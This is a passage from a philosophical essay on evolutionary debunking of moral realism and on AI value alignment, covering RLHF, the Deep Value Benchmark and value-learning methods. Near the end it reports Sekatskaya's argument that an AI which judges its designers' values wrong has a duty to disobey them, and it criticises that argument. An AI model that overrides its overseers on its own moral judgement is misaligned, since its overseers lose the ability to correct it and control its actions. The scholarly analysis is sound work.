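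A realist may instead say that a sensation isn't pain unless the person minds it. This makes pain's badness depend partly on what Street counts as an attitude, even if the minding is a felt aversion. Skarsaune thinks Street's test for realism is too strict, because realists such as Parfit mean only that value doesn't depend on our beliefs or judgements about it. Hewitt defines realism in much the same way, so she and Street could agree that pain is bad because of a felt aversion and disagree only about whether to call this realism.

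The exception also depends on Hewitt's claim that we get the concept of badness from the feeling. If she is right, Nadia makes no further judgement about her own hunger that selection could have distorted. If she is wrong, Nadia knows directly only that her hunger is unpleasant, and selection would have led her to judge that unpleasant feelings are bad, in a sense that gives people reasons, whether or not that was true. And Nadia doesn't feel her baby's hunger, so to show that it gives her a reason to get up, Hewitt needs the argument she used to persuade Ben that Anna's toothache mattered. Selection may have influenced how convincing people find that argument.

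### Which kinds of objective value are at risk

Street's argument applies to claims that a value holds independently of the attitudes that natural selection influenced. If those attitudes help make things valuable, it is not surprising that our judgements often match the facts about value.

| Kind of value | Is it at risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value that appears to belong to the object | No | The claim is only that the meat looks delicious, and selection helps to explain why hungry people see it that way |
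| Felt value | Partly | People know directly how their experiences feel, but perhaps not that the feelings are bad whatever anyone's attitude |
| Intrinsic value | Only if it doesn't depend on attitudes | Selection may have given us a taste for certain vases whether or not they are beautiful in Moore's sense, but a person who has worth because she values herself is not relying on luck |
| Communal value | No | People's evolved attitudes help to determine what they accept, or would accept under ideal conditions |
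| What is good for someone, on Railton's account | No | It depends on what that person would want if fully informed |
| Physical order as value | Yes, though the measurements are safe | A thermometer doesn't depend on our values, but the claim that order is good does |
| Attitude-independent value | Yes | Selection could have produced the same judgements if the value facts were different, or if there were none |

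Railton calls himself a realist, but Street classifies his account of a person's good as antirealist, because what is good for someone can change when her attitudes do. A stricter naturalist might say that a long life is good for a person whatever she wants. The value fact would then be an ordinary fact about how long she lives, which we can easily find out. But we would still have to work out that her good consists in this fact, and Street thinks we could do so only by relying on the value judgements that selection influenced.

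Street's opponents can ask whether she relied on evolved values to reach her own theory. She answers that an alien with completely different values could reach the same conclusion about what value is from the same arguments. That seems right for values like caring for one's children. But she and the alien would have to agree about what counts as a good reason to believe something, and Street suspects that her dilemma also applies to realism about reasons for belief. Someone could accept this and remain an antirealist about both reasons for action and reasons for belief, but then the case for antirealism also rests on standards that depend on us.

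### What two communities should do

Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) discusses Timothy Williamson's 2025 reply to Street. Street had imagined two communities, much like Horgan and Timmons's humans and Martians, whose attitudes led them to use "good" for different natural properties. She argued that if no independent standard showed either use to be better, neither community could accuse the other of a mistake, and value would not be objective in the way realists want. Williamson replied that both communities may still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. He added that their attitudes determine only which property the word picks out, and that one of these properties may be more natural than the other.

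If Williamson is right that people's attitudes help determine what "good" refers to, it is easier to see how evolved judgements could often be true. People would not just be lucky if they often used the word correctly. Clarke-Doane agrees that this sort of realism is easy to defend, but he thinks it leaves people without an answer when they have to decide what to do.

The human and the Martian who had to decide together whether to tell a lie were in this position. Telling them they ought to follow the human standard doesn't help, because by the Martian standard they ought to follow the Martian one. Clarke-Doane concludes that knowing facts about value is not enough to settle what to do. Parfit would say there is most reason to follow one of the standards, whatever anyone's attitudes. But he would have to explain how creatures that evolved by natural selection could have recognised which one.

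## What a system trained on human judgements could track

Evolution shaped human judgement without anyone deciding what it should track, whereas engineers choose what to train an AI system on. They mostly have human judgements to work with. A language model first learns to predict text people have written. Raters then compare or score its answers, and the engineers adjust it to give more answers like the ones the raters preferred. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

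The method suits tasks in which people can recognise a good result that they couldn't produce themselves. Dale and Saad mention a model that learned to do a backflip from about a thousand human choices between pairs of attempts. The people choosing didn't need to be gymnasts, because anyone can see which attempt looks more like a backflip, but it is less clear that anyone can tell which of two actions is better.

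### Which attitudes are the system's own

To apply the tests for tracking to a language model, we have to say which attitudes are its own, since it can describe the values of a Stoic, a Viking or a tobacco lobbyist without holding them all. Here, its own attitudes are the dispositions that training leaves in it, such as what it tends to recommend or refuse when nobody has asked it to speak for someone else. Like the setting of the thermostat's dial, these dispositions need not involve any feeling.

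The anthropologist in Clara's town could describe the inheritance custom accurately while loathing it. Similarly, a model may describe a moral view well without applying it when giving advice.

Lu (2026) holds in *Meta-ethics and AI* that an AI has its own ethics only if it can work out moral principles for itself, intend to follow them, and revise them when they conflict. Lu compares Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 using evaluation methods that people had designed, with AlphaGo and its successors, which found new Go strategies that professionals later studied. By Lu's standard, current language models only reflect the ethics of the people who made them. The tests for tracking are less demanding, since a thermometer passes both without working anything out. But dispositions that a system got from its trainers can still distort its verdicts.

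Engineers can run the first test more cleanly on a model than on Ruth, because they can keep the model exactly the same and change only the facts of the case. The second test is harder. Suppose they train a model to recommend cheerful plans, and it then calls cheerful plans good. Its verdicts may follow its dispositions, or the training may have changed both at once, since the same numbers inside the model produce both.

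### When approval and suffering come apart

Suppose a company trains a system to judge care plans for nursing homes. Raters read 1,000 plans and label each one good or bad. The system has to choose between two hypotheses:

1. A plan is good if raters approve of it.
2. A plan is good if it reduces the residents' suffering.

The hypotheses agree on 950 plans. They conflict on the other 50 because raters like plans that sound warm and dislike plans that sound harsh. One harsh-sounding plan, for example, has staff wake a resident at night and turn her to prevent bedsores. The label matches what raters approve of in 49 of these 50 cases, and in the other a rater pressed the wrong button.

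Assume that each label has a 98 per cent chance of being correct, whichever hypothesis is true. The calculation uses the same rule for revising odds as the example of Nadia and her baby:

1. Both hypotheses make the labels on the 950 plans equally probable, so those labels leave the odds unchanged.
2. Each of the 49 labels has a probability of 98 per cent if good means approved and 2 per cent if good means reducing suffering. Each one therefore multiplies the odds in favour of approval by 98 / 2, or 49.
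3. The slip divides the odds by 49.
4. The labels together multiply the odds by 49⁴⁸, which is about 10⁸¹.

Even a designer who began a billion times more confident in the suffering hypothesis would have to give it up. The labels record approval, so the system hasn't malfunctioned.

To learn more than what raters approve of, the system needs a model of how raters make mistakes. The table shows the results of combining the suffering hypothesis with different assumptions about how reliable the raters are on the 50 disputed plans. Both hypotheses start out equally likely.

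| How often raters are right about suffering on the 50 plans | Odds in favour of approval |
|---|---|
| 98% of the time | About 10⁸¹ to 1 |
| Half the time | About 8 trillion to 1 |
| 2% of the time | 1 to 1 |

So the system has to model the raters as wrong in a particular direction on particular plans, rather than as merely guessing, and even then the labels only produce a tie. The first row exaggerates the evidence because it treats the 49 labels as independent, when the raters' liking for warm wording may have caused them all. But a system that accounted for this would already have part of a model of rater error.

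Evidence from another source, such as nurses' records of how much pain residents were in a month later, wouldn't by itself show which hypothesis is correct. Both hypotheses are consistent with the warm plans having left people in more pain. They differ on whether this made the plans bad.

Showing the raters the records would help more. If they then changed 45 of the 50 labels, the system would have good evidence that they had been trying to judge suffering and had judged it badly. It could learn to predict what raters would approve of if they knew the results, which is close to Lewis's account of value. To track more than informed approval, it would need the premise that suffering is bad whatever informed raters think. If Hewitt is right, this premise is true and the nurses were recording badness. But the system couldn't learn that she is right from more labels of the same kind.

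### Imitating people or starting from principles

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) make a similar point about all systems that learn values by imitation. The fact that few people tell the truth doesn't imply that lying is right. Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values would fill the logical gap, but Kim and colleagues think this premise is self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in each other.

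They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon producing racist abuse. A robotic wheelchair did better, learning to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. But those pedestrians were considerate, and on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle.

Kim and colleagues would rather base a system on principles and use observation only to supply facts. One of their principles tests for consistency. A thief steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. He can't reasonably believe that he would still get away with it if everyone with the same reasons did the same, because the shop would install better security. A system could apply this test without consulting anyone's moral intuitions.

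However, the designers would still have to choose the test, and if they chose badly, the system would apply a bad principle consistently. Anchoring therefore makes the system depend less on the raters' judgement and more on the designers'. This may be an improvement, particularly if the designers have thought harder about ethics than the raters, but the system still depends on human opinion.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

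In the nursing-home example, the labels clearly favour one hypothesis. But sometimes the evidence fits two hypotheses equally well, and what a system learns then depends on which kind of pattern it tends to pick up. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in this situation.

They imagine a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain her options, even if she has to wait longer. By coincidence, all these doctors specialise in family medicine. An assistant could conclude either that she wants a say in her treatment or that she likes family doctors. To find out which, someone would have to offer her a choice between a surgeon who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't.

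The benchmark does this with many artificial users. Each user prefers one "deep" value to another and one "shallow" feature to another. The eleven values include duties from W. D. Ross's moral theory, such as not harming others, and social values, such as tradition. The shallow features include formal and informal forms of address. The test works as follows:

1. The model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always picks, for example, the option that avoids harm in formal language over the one that promotes justice in informal language.
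2. The researchers then swap the features, so that avoiding harm comes with informal language and justice with formal language.
3. The model predicts which option this user would choose.
4. Its score is the proportion of predictions that follow the value.

The nine models, from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families, averaged 0.30, and all of them scored below the 0.50 expected from guessing. In the main comparison of prompts, scores ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Giving the models more examples made almost no difference, and the larger model did worse in three of five pairs from the same family. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, and telling them to go by the deeper value raised it only to 0.33.

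The examples support both answers equally, so a model that predicts the formal option hasn't overlooked any evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this a worst case and accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. The low scores under explicit instructions are harder to excuse. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so they seem to have trouble inferring the value behind a series of choices.

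People might have trouble with this too. In one check, 91 per cent of participants' predictions matched the choice that fitted the value, but the participants already knew which value the user preferred. The study didn't retrain any models, and the newest it tested date from April 2025, so later systems may do better.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model tracks attitude-independent value. Ashkinaze and colleagues explain deep values partly as what people want to want, which makes them attitudes. The models were also predicting a user's choices, not making their own. The results do show that the models are biased towards superficial explanations. If the same bias affects training, which the study did not test, a model trained on the nursing-home labels might learn the warm wording before it learned anything about pain.

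### Learning how people weigh their values

Other researchers have tried to make the values a system learns explicit. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start with a list of values already chosen for the task. From people's comparisons and behaviour, the system learns how well each action serves each value (the "grounding") and how much weight each person gives to each value (that person's "value system"). They tested the method on two simulations, one about firefighters and one about drivers choosing routes on a road network inspired by Shanghai's.

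Suppose that the values are safety and saving fuel, and that the system has already learned the grounding. The main road scores 8 for safety and 3 for fuel, while the short cut scores 4 and 9. If a driver gives safety a weight of w, and fuel the remaining 1 − w, the routes are worth:

main road = 8w + 3(1 − w)

short cut = 4w + 9(1 − w)

With a weight of 0.7 on safety, the main road is worth 6.5 and the short cut 5.5, so the driver takes the main road. But any weight above 0.6 would lead to the same choice. More generally, many different sets of values can explain the same behaviour. Watching the driver choose between other routes would narrow the range of possible weights, unless the safer routes also tended to save fuel. The researchers report that such correlations between values made the road simulation difficult.

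*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a whole society. Its method finds one grounding for everybody and groups people with similar weights. It assumes that people nearly agree about what the values mean, as the researchers say happens in medicine, but not about how much each value matters.

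This method recovers something close to communal value in its simplest form, because it depends on what people actually accept rather than what they would accept if they were better informed. It also doesn't give a single answer when groups disagree. On the island of farmers and sailors, it would identify two value systems without determining which, if either, was better.

The system would also have difficulty with Clara. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure how well a shared grounding fits a society by subtracting from 1 the average proportion of comparisons on which people disagree with it. Suppose Clara is the only one of the town's 1,000 adults who disagrees with the grounding about which inheritance customs are fairer, and she disagrees about every pair. The grounding would still score 0.999. The system would describe the town's idea of fairness accurately, but if Clara was right,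 it would count her correct judgements as a small error.

### Gabriel's case for shared beliefs

Perhaps a system doesn't need to get beyond what people believe. The philosopher Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that we can align AI with human values, meaning make it act in accordance with them, without first settling whether any values are objective:

1. In practice, engineers can align a system only with some set of beliefs about value, and not with value itself.
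2. If objective values exist and people's beliefs track them, this is a reason to use those beliefs.
3. If there are no objective values, shared beliefs are still useful, because they help communities to cooperate and would often prevent a system from serving malicious goals.
4. So it can make sense to align AI with beliefs about value either way.

This leaves out the possibility that objective values exist and people's beliefs miss them. Gabriel denies that AI can become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be mistaken. People who have had hard lives may want little because they have learned to expect little, like the contented widows in Clara's town. Kim and colleagues cite a constitutional convention in Pennsylvania that voted 77 to 45 in the 1830s to deny black men the vote. A system that had learned from the delegates would presumably have agreed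 with them.

Gabriel doesn't think the solution is to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He doubts that any existing theory is the whole truth. Following John Rawls, he also thinks that even if someone discovered the true theory, evidence and argument would not persuade everyone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Building that theory into a powerful technology would then impose it on those who rejected it.

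He looks instead for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. One possibility is human rights, which various traditions support for different reasons. Another is the principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society or moral beliefs. He also considers ways of combining individual opinions, such as voting.

But fairness is itself a value, and some communities reject Gabriel's assumption that people are free and equal. He says we may need to build in limits on oppressive practices even where a society widely supports them. Supporters of those practices would see the limits as an imposition too. Gabriel could reply that a few limits impose much less than a complete moral theory, which seems right. However, he would then be relying on the judgement that oppression is wrong even where most people accept it, and we can ask whether that judgement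 tracks anything beyond our own attitudes.

### Why debunking arguments still matter

Dale and Saad argue that evolutionary debunking matters to alignment on many views of what value is and what AI should aim at. An approach based on shared beliefs may therefore be vulnerable to debunking, even though Street's dilemma threatens values that are supposed to hold regardless of anyone's attitudes.

If the aim is to satisfy human preferences, people may want AI to consider evidence about where their own values came from. Evolution may have shaped our ideas of fairness because they helped our ancestors cooperate. If the aim is to follow a fair procedure, this could affect which procedure we should use.

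Debunking arguments can matter even if value depends on attitudes. Suppose wrong acts are those that people would condemn after learning all the facts and reflecting on them. A woman believes that wasting food is always wrong, but she and everyone else would drop this belief if they learned how it evolved. Evidence about how the belief evolved is then evidence that wasting food is not always wrong. She is mistaken by her own standard, though she isn't relying on luck in the way Street's realist is.

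There is also a practical danger that an advanced AI system could change its values after meeting a debunking argument, even a bad one. Hiding such arguments from it would probably fail, since it could find them online or work them out itself. Training it to respond to them is also risky. For example, a system that learned to reject favouritism towards our own species might go on to reject special concern for friends and family. Dale and Saad would rather have a system that changes its values too little, because one bad change could make an otherwise safe system dangerous.

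They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. One member might be a utilitarian, another might believe in strict duties, and a third might follow common sense. To test this, they propose giving the members invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The members would then vote, in a made-up scenario, on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. If the rules require unanimity, one vote against would prevent the killing.

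The proposal depends on the members making different mistakes. The results of the Deep Value Benchmark are not encouraging, since any two models gave the same answer 74 per cent of the time on average. If each had followed the value at random in 30 per cent of cases, they would have agreed only 58 per cent of the time. Those models had not been told to take different outlooks, but it is uncertain how much such instructions change a model's judgements. Dale and Saad recognise the danger of groupthink and would also let humans veto decisions.

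### Would a system that knew what is good do it?

Even if a system learned the facts about value, it might not act on them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an intelligent agent could in theory have any goal, however trivial or bizarre. In his best-known example, a superintelligent system whose overriding goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth, including the people who gave it the goal, into paperclips. Myers and Everett apply the thesis to morality in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, pointing out that a system can become more intelligent without becoming more moral.

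Heylighen thinks such scenarios are highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence completely from values. In living things, he argues, the two evolved together and both serve survival and growth. But Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, and the history of organisms doesn't show what is possible for a machine, especially if, as Heylighen believes, present AI has no inherent values. The thesis also doesn't show that a paperclip maximiser is likely, since that depends on what training produces.

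*a testable approach to ai value alignment* accepts the thesis in general but points out a limit to it. Some goals, unlike making paperclips, refer to a property that the system has to investigate. A rational system could have any goal, but it couldn't believe just anything about that property. For example, a system with the goal of reducing suffering could not rationally go on favouring the warm care plans after reading the nurses' records. This is reassuring only if training has given the system that goal, and in the nursing-home example the labels tracked approval instead.

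Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more hopeful. She argues that if moral realism is true, an advanced AI might come to share our values without anyone forcing it to:

1. If moral truths are objective in the way mathematical truths are, then humans, AI systems and extraterrestrials could all discover the same ones.
2. A genuine moral agent pursues what it has found to be good, whatever anyone orders it to do.
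3. So an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values, and would disagree with us only where we were wrong about them.

She claims only that there is "a decent chance" of such agreement, because it would remain an open question what the objective values are and how anyone discovers them. The comparison with mathematics is weakest here, because mathematicians can check a machine's proof step by step, but we have no similar way to check a new claim about what is good. Agreement from a system that had learned from human writing would also do little to confirm our views. It would be weaker evidence than meeting people who had never cared about future Tuesdays and who decided by themselves that this was a mistake.

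The second premise is also doubtful. Sekatskaya herself stresses that recognising an obligation is different from having to fulfil it, because free agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. An AI that was free enough to be a moral agent would therefore also be free to ignore the obligations it recognised. Railton's clever crook, for example, understands that his conduct is unjust and carries on. If "genuine moral agent" means one that does what it finds to be good, the second premise is true by definition, but we would need another reason to expect training to produce such an agent.

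Mackie thought that objective values, if there were any, would motivate anyone who knew about them. If he was right about that and such values exist, a system that knew them would have some motive to act well. But realists who deny that knowing about objective values must motivate, in order to escape Mackie's argument from strangeness, lose this reason for expecting a system that knows what is good to do what is good.

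Sekatskaya also concludes that an AI which found its designers' values to be wrong would have a duty to disobey them. The designers would struggle to distinguish such disobedience from a fault in training. Suppose the nursing-home system starts rejecting plans that the raters like. The nurses can check a claim that residents on those plans get more bedsores, but if the system claims to have discovered that something else matters more than the residents' pain, no medical record will show whether that is true. Dale and Saad suggest training systems to ask for a human overseer's approval before any high-stakes action, which would at least give the nurses time to object.
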